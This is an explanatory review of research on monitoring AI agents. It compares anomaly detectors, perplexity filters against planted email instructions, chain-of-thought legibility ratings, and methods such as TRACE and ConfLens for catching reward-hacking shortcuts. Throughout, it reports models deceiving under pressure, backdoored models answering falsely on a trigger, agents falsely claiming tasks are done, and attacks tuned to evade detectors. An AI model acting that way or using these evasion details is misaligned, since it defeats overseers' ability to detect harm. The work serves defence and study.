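Security teams have used behavioural baselines on people and computers for much longer than on AI agents. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) compared such methods in November on a simulated company with 200 employees, 23 services and 26 types of attack. The simulation included harmless activity that resembles an attack, such as nightly backups and emergency repairs, but no AI agents.

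| Method | False alarms a day | Attacks found | Attacks found within 10 false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual sequences of events | 14,000 | 58% | 4% |
| Behaviour baselines | 317 | 56% | 7% |
| Tuned rules | 62 | 60% | 52% |
| Combined signals | 290 | 62% | 10% |
| Combined signals, weighted by rarity | 30 | 62% | 49% |
| Combined signals, weighted by rarity, with tuned rules | 11 | 63% | 63% |
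| As above, linking related accounts and devices | 19 | 71% | 71% |

To combine signals, the system keeps a running risk r for each person, device or service. Each new signal with weight w updates the risk:

r ← 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

Two signals with weights of 0.5 raise the risk from 0 to 0.75, which is enough for an alert. The weight depends on the signal's own score, s, and on how many times a day, f, the rule behind it fires:

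w = s / (1 + f/10)

A signal with a score of 0.8 has a weight of 0.73 if its rule fires once a day, but only 0.08 if it fires 90 times. Three signals with the lower weight would raise the risk to just 0.22. Events that happen all the time therefore have little effect on the risk, however suspicious they look in isolation.

The plain version of combining signals still raised 290 false alarms a day. Much of the improvement came from the rarity weights and from tuning, in which the system uses a warm-up period to find and silence rules that keep firing on harmless activity. With a limit of ten false alarms a day, tuned rules alone found 52% of attacks, and combining them with other signals added 11 to 19 percentage points.

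These results are probably a best case, because the simulated company recorded everything and Canale had tuned the rules on some of the attack types. A complete system, with a language model reviewing some of the alerts, found 61% of all attacks but only 17% of those whose types were held back from tuning. On a set of real login records, the methods only once found the test attackers' activity within the limit of ten false alarms a day.

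### Harmful acts that look ordinary

A monitor that flags unusual behaviour will miss harm done through ordinary actions. Fernandez proves a version of this for rule checkers that approve or reject each action separately. If the checker approves every step of both a normal run and one that has drifted, its output is the same for both, so nothing calculated from that output can tell them apart. In the simulation, the rules never flagged the drifting agent, but this was guaranteed because none of its tools were forbidden.

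The same reasoning applies to a score based only on which tools an agent calls and in what order. A harmful run that calls the usual tools in the usual order will get a normal score. For example, sending an email to the wrong person counts the same as sending it to the right one.

Attackers may also be able to influence the features a detector relies on. In one test, Abbasi and colleagues changed a superficial feature of the record that an attacker could control, and one detector went from catching 77% of attacked runs to catching 3%. They did not test whether the altered attacks would still work.

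GPTZero and Pangram similarly miss text from base models, but a monitor that misses a hijacked agent may leave an attack undiscovered.

Judging whether an ordinary action is harmful usually requires knowing what the user asked for. Bollinger and colleagues report that their experts favoured signs that depend on the task, such as an agent doing far more than its task requires. Nobody has validated these signs on confirmed cases of an AI escaping control. AlignmentCheck also compares actions with the user's request, which may be why it worked on a benchmark where the trained detectors failed.

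Most of AlignmentCheck's alerts would be false if attacks were rare. On AgentDojo, the version using Llama 3.3 flagged 90% of hijacked runs and 17% of harmless ones, while the version using Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 88% and 4%. If 2% of sessions contained an attack, about 10% of the alerts would be real with Llama and 32% with Claude. On AgentDrift, the Claude version flagged 31% of harmless runs, so about 5% of its alerts would be real at the same attack rate.

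## Judging what AI agents read and think by how predictable it is

A monitor can score the emails and web pages an agent reads, or the reasoning it writes before it acts, instead of its actions. Researchers have tested predictability filters on what agents read. No published test seems to have flagged reasoning only because its likelihood crossed a threshold, so the case against doing that is inferred from related experiments.

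### Perplexity filters for planted instructions

Attackers who plant instructions in an email sometimes add a string of random-looking tokens, chosen by trial and error to make the agent more likely to obey. These strings have very high surprisal. To catch them, a perplexity filter scores whatever the agent retrieves and blocks it if the perplexity is too high.

Suppose an email has 400 ordinary tokens that average 4 bits, followed by 20 random ones that average 14. The average for the whole email is

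(400 × 4 + 20 × 14) / 420 ≈ 4.5 bits

The random string raises the email's perplexity only from 16 to about 22, and many harmless emails might score higher than that. A windowed filter, like the one meant to catch phrases inserted to sway an AI judge, would find a 20-token run with a perplexity of 16,384.

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested both kinds of filter at Google DeepMind. In their scenario, a user's conversation with Gemini contains a passport number, and the user asks it to summarize the latest email. The email tells Gemini to send the number to an attacker. One automated attack added random tokens to a plain request and kept those that made Gemini more likely to comply. Two others, Actor Critic and TAP, used a language model to write and refine the request in ordinary language.

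The table shows the share of attacks that the whole-text filter caught when its threshold flagged 1% of harmless emails.

| Attack | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 75% | 68.75% |
| Actor Critic | 0% | 0% |
| TAP | 0% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues tried windows of different sizes, and a 20-token window worked best, catching 90.5% of random-token attacks at the same 1% false-positive rate. The samples were probably small, since 68.75% is exactly 11 out of 16. That false-positive rate is also high for an inbox. If one email in 10,000 contained a random-token attack, the windowed filter would raise about 110 false alarms for each attack it caught.

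Shi and colleagues warn that code, web addresses and mathematics may naturally have high perplexity, and that no single threshold or window size may suit every topic. They set their threshold using emails, so an agent that reads bug reports could trigger many more false alarms.

### Why fluent instructions get through

Ordinary emails often contain requests. "Please send me your passport number" has the same perplexity whether a travel agent or a thief wrote it, if the rest of the email is the same. Whether the request is malicious depends on the sender's purpose and the user's wishes, which a perplexity filter doesn't measure. Lowering the threshold would block ordinary emails along with the fluent attacks.

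The filter works best on random tokens, which have also become less useful to attackers. Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of planted instructions, then repeated the attacks without any filter. In the email scenario, the random-token attack succeeded 4% of the time, down from 75% against Gemini 2.0. TAP's success rate fell only from 99.8% to 54%, and in a similar scenario with calendar invitations it was still 95%.

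Another detector, much like AlignmentCheck, used a language model to check whether the agent's next action was plausible given the user's request, without using the email itself. It worked well even against attacks that Shi and colleagues had tuned to evade it. It could still miss an attack that resembles the request, such as one that changes the address when a user asks the agent to forward some emails.

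### What makes reasoning predictable or surprising

A chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts, might have low perplexity because the problem is routine or because the model was trained on similar problems. High perplexity might come from a hard problem, unusual notation, or a mixture of languages.

A few words account for most of the uncertainty in a chain of thought. In *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026), the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total, and transition words contributed most of it. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) found that "maybe", "wait" and "check" were common in high-entropy stretches. Average entropy therefore roughly measures how often a model hesitates or changes course, which can happen whether it is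 planning a theft or checking a sum.

Even a very uncertain token may say little about the substance of the reasoning. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, split the entropy at each position into three parts:

H = H_b(s) + s × H_S + (1 − s) × H_C

Here s is the probability that the next token is a connective or formatting mark, and H_b(s) is the entropy of the choice between one of those and a content token. H_S is the uncertainty about which connective or mark comes next, and H_C is the uncertainty about which content token comes next.

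Suppose a model is equally likely to write a connective or content at one point, with four equally likely connectives and only one possible content token. The entropy there is 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 0 = 2 bits. At another point, the model is certain to write a number, and 12 and 7 are equally likely. The entropy there is only 1 bit, even though the choice of number matters more. In models trained on mathematics or on other models' reasoning, connectives and formatting made up 26% to 41% of the fifth of positions with the highest entropy.

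Researchers disagree about what the remaining uncertainty means. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) describes high-entropy tokens as points where the reasoning can branch. But *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that fewer than 10% of these tokens had a role in planning, and that most reflected variations in phrasing or calculation. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (July 2026) reviewed such work and found no consensus.

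The predictability of code and mathematics depends on who wrote them. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) reports that code snippets and parts of formulas typically have low entropy for the model writing them, whereas Shi and colleagues expect code and mathematics in retrieved text to have high perplexity. A model that has just set up an equation can predict the next symbol with little uncertainty, but an equation in someone else's email can be hard to predict. A threshold chosen for an agent's inputs may therefore be useless for its reasoning.

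### Reasoning that drifts from ordinary language

Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding only correct final answers, which leaves the wording of the reasoning free to change. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that this kind of training, unlike fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples, sets no upper limit on how far a model can drift from human language. The proof shows only that unlimited drift is possible, so they also ran experiments.

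They trained small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on grade-school mathematics, using each method. Other models then tried to guess each answer from part of the reasoning, without seeing the question. Reinforcement learning made Llama's and Gemma's reasoning harder to follow than fine-tuning did, but made almost no difference to Qwen's. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, so it had less new behaviour to learn.

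*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found an apparently opposite trend, in which similar training made reasoning increasingly predictable to the base model. The two results are compatible if, as Sullivan and Koller suggest, training reinforces existing solutions on familiar tasks and produces new language on unfamiliar ones. In that case, the same training method could raise or lower perplexity without any change in the model's intentions.

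The drift also differed between training runs. Llama models from separate reinforcement-learning runs were worse at following each other's reasoning than separately fine-tuned ones, and the same was true of Gemma. A perplexity threshold that suits one version of a model may therefore fail on the next. The experiments used a single dataset and models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, but Sullivan and Koller also reproduce a stranger example from GPT-5, in which "Ear illusions" appears in the model's reasoning shortly before the final steps of some code. A perplexity monitor would probably flag this, but the flag wouldn't show whether the model was planning anything harmful.

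Harmful plans can also be written in plain English. A sentence about tricking the user into giving up a password, for example, needs no rare words. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), when models exploit flaws in their training or follow planted instructions, their reasoning often states this explicitly. Text that openly describes a plan to do harm can therefore have low perplexity, just as high perplexity can have innocent causes.

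### Token probabilities and deception

Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) came closest to a direct test in *Confidently Deceptive*. They averaged the probabilities of all the tokens in a response, including the reasoning, and treated a low average as a sign of deception. They compared this with asking the model how likely its answer was to be true. Another model, which agreed well with human raters, judged which responses were deceptive.

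The table gives AUROC for five combinations of model and benchmark. The prompts put the models under pressure but did not tell them to give false answers.

| Model and benchmark | Low token probability | Low stated belief |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, DeceptionBench | 0.603 | 0.884 |
| Qwen3-32B, MASK | 0.608 | 0.864 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, DeceptionBench | 0.754 | 0.600 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, DeceptionBench | 0.522 | 0.716 |
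| GLM-4.7-Flash, MASK | 0.737 | 0.825 |

Token probability did better only for GPT-OSS, a result based on 33 deceptive responses. When Asad and colleagues also included responses to prompts that requested falsehoods, token probability's AUROC on DeceptionBench was 0.463 for Qwen and 0.401 for GLM, slightly worse than chance. Those figures partly reflect differences between the prompts.

Token probability worked best on models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely when a trigger appeared, such as a morning timestamp. It separated false answers from correct ones with an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.98 in five of six cases, and 0.45 in the sixth. False answers can therefore have low probability, but anyone using this to monitor a particular model would need to know in advance whether that holds for it. The score averages probability over the model's reasoning, its answer and its statements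 about its confidence, so these results can't show how well the reasoning alone would work.

Results for an agent that operates a computer were no better. In *CURA* (2026), the best measure based on token log-probabilities scored 0.687 at distinguishing true from false claims that the agent had finished a task. Several signals based only on the agent's behaviour did better.

Counting reasoning tokens does not require analyzing their wording. *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (2026) found that three models used fewer reasoning tokens on average when told to answer truthfully than when told to lie or to disregard the truth. The finding compares groups of responses, and the researchers left detecting individual lies to future work.

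### Rating whether a person could follow the reasoning

A monitor that reads for meaning needs reasoning it can understand. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, October 2025) proposes having a language model rate reasoning from 0 to 4 on two qualities. Legibility is whether the user could follow the reasoning, and gibberish scores 0. Coverage is whether the reasoning includes all the steps the user would need to reach the answer.

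The researchers checked the ratings by damaging good chains of thought. Encoding the text or replacing words with nonsense cut legibility to half the maximum or less. Removing an important step lowered coverage but often left legibility intact. A perplexity score might not detect a missing step, since the remaining sentences can be as predictable as before.

Emmons and colleagues then rated five models' correct answers to hard questions. Average legibility ranged from 97.3% for Qwen3 235B to 99.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and average coverage from 95.3% for Qwen3 235B to 99.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are older models answering benchmark questions, so the scores don't rule out worse drift in newer agents.

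A surprising formula doesn't lower the ratings if the user can follow it, but reasoning in a different language from the prompt still lowers the legibility score. The ratings also don't measure intent, so a clear, complete plan to deceive someone could get full marks. Emmons and colleagues intended the ratings to track whether a monitor could read a model's reasoning under normal conditions, and recommend separate tests for models that try to evade monitoring.

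### How early a model can obtain the reward

Legible reasoning may still have little to do with how the model found its answer. If the answer to a maths problem is hidden in the problem's ID number, a model can copy it and then write a plausible derivation. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, designed a test called TRACE to catch this:

1. Cut the chain of thought at several points.
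2. Make the model answer immediately at each point, and record the average reward.
3. Plot the reward against the share of the reasoning used, and calculate the area under the curve.

Suppose the cuts come at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. A model that copies the answer might get average rewards of 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1 and 1, which gives an area of about 0.93. A model that works out the answer might get 0, 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, which gives an area of 0.25. TRACE flags a response if its area is larger than the average for the same model before reinforcement learning.

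Wang and colleagues trained models on tasks with deliberate loopholes. To confirm cheating, they removed the loophole or supplied a wrong hint. In one maths test with leaked answers, TRACE reached an F1 score near 1.0, while a much larger model that read the reasoning levelled off near 0.7. On code, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the larger model scored below 0.1.

They also tracked the length of the reasoning and the KL loss, a measure of how far a model has moved from its starting point. Both changed similarly whether or not the model was learning to cheat. This is evidence against using distance from the original model as a sign of cheating, though the comparison is between whole models during training, not individual chains of thought.

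TRACE ignores how usual the wording is, so it doesn't penalise notation or unusual language. But an honest model can also answer an easy question early, just as an honest drafter can write a predictable claim. Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing hard maths problems. TRACE also requires a way to calculate the reward, a starting model that doesn't cheat, and reasoning that can be cut short. One small model learned to skip its reasoning, so TRACE could not be used to test it.

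### Committing to an answer too soon

*When Confidence Rises Too Early* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) introduced ConfLens, a method that doesn't need a reward. After each step of reasoning, ConfLens prompts the model for an answer and measures the entropy of its next-token probabilities. Low entropy means the model has largely settled on an answer. ConfLens adds up this confidence over the whole chain of thought, so a model that settles early gets a high score.

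The table gives F1 scores for detecting shortcuts taken by Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The explicit hint was a statement that a Stanford professor thought the answer was a certain value. The hidden hint put the answer in the prompt without identifying it as the answer. The faulty reward also accepted some wrong answers, such as any multiple of 5 in maths.

| Task and shortcut | Model reading the reasoning | TRACE | ConfLens |
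|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, explicit hint | 0.641 | 0.658 | 0.732 |
| Maths, hidden hint | 0.622 | 0.902 | 0.904 |
| Maths, faulty reward | 0.602 | 0.908 | 0.906 |
| Code, explicit hint | 0.627 | 0.626 | 0.633 |
| Code, hidden hint | 0.384 | 0.658 | 0.748 |
| Code, faulty reward | 0.522 | 0.738 | 0.796 |

ConfLens was about as accurate as TRACE on two of the maths tests and better on most of the others. It was also faster, taking 0.35 seconds per maths response compared with TRACE's 3.82. Neither method was much use for explicit hints in code.

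ConfLens also measures predictability, but of the answer the model is about to give rather than the wording of its reasoning. Performance depends heavily on which answer is scored. When Zhang and colleagues instead scored the likelihood of the correct answer after each step, the AUROC on maths was 0.947 for hidden hints, which pointed to the correct answer, but 0.100 for the faulty reward, which led the model to wrong answers.

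An early commitment suggests that the later reasoning was unnecessary, but doesn't prove it. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) tried to measure directly how much a model's answer depends on its reasoning. They blocked the model's access to its reasoning and recorded how much its answer probabilities changed. They compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%, yet the measure made DeepSeek's answers look more dependent on its reasoning. A measure of how sensitive the answer was to small changes in the reasoning tokens ranked the two models as expected.
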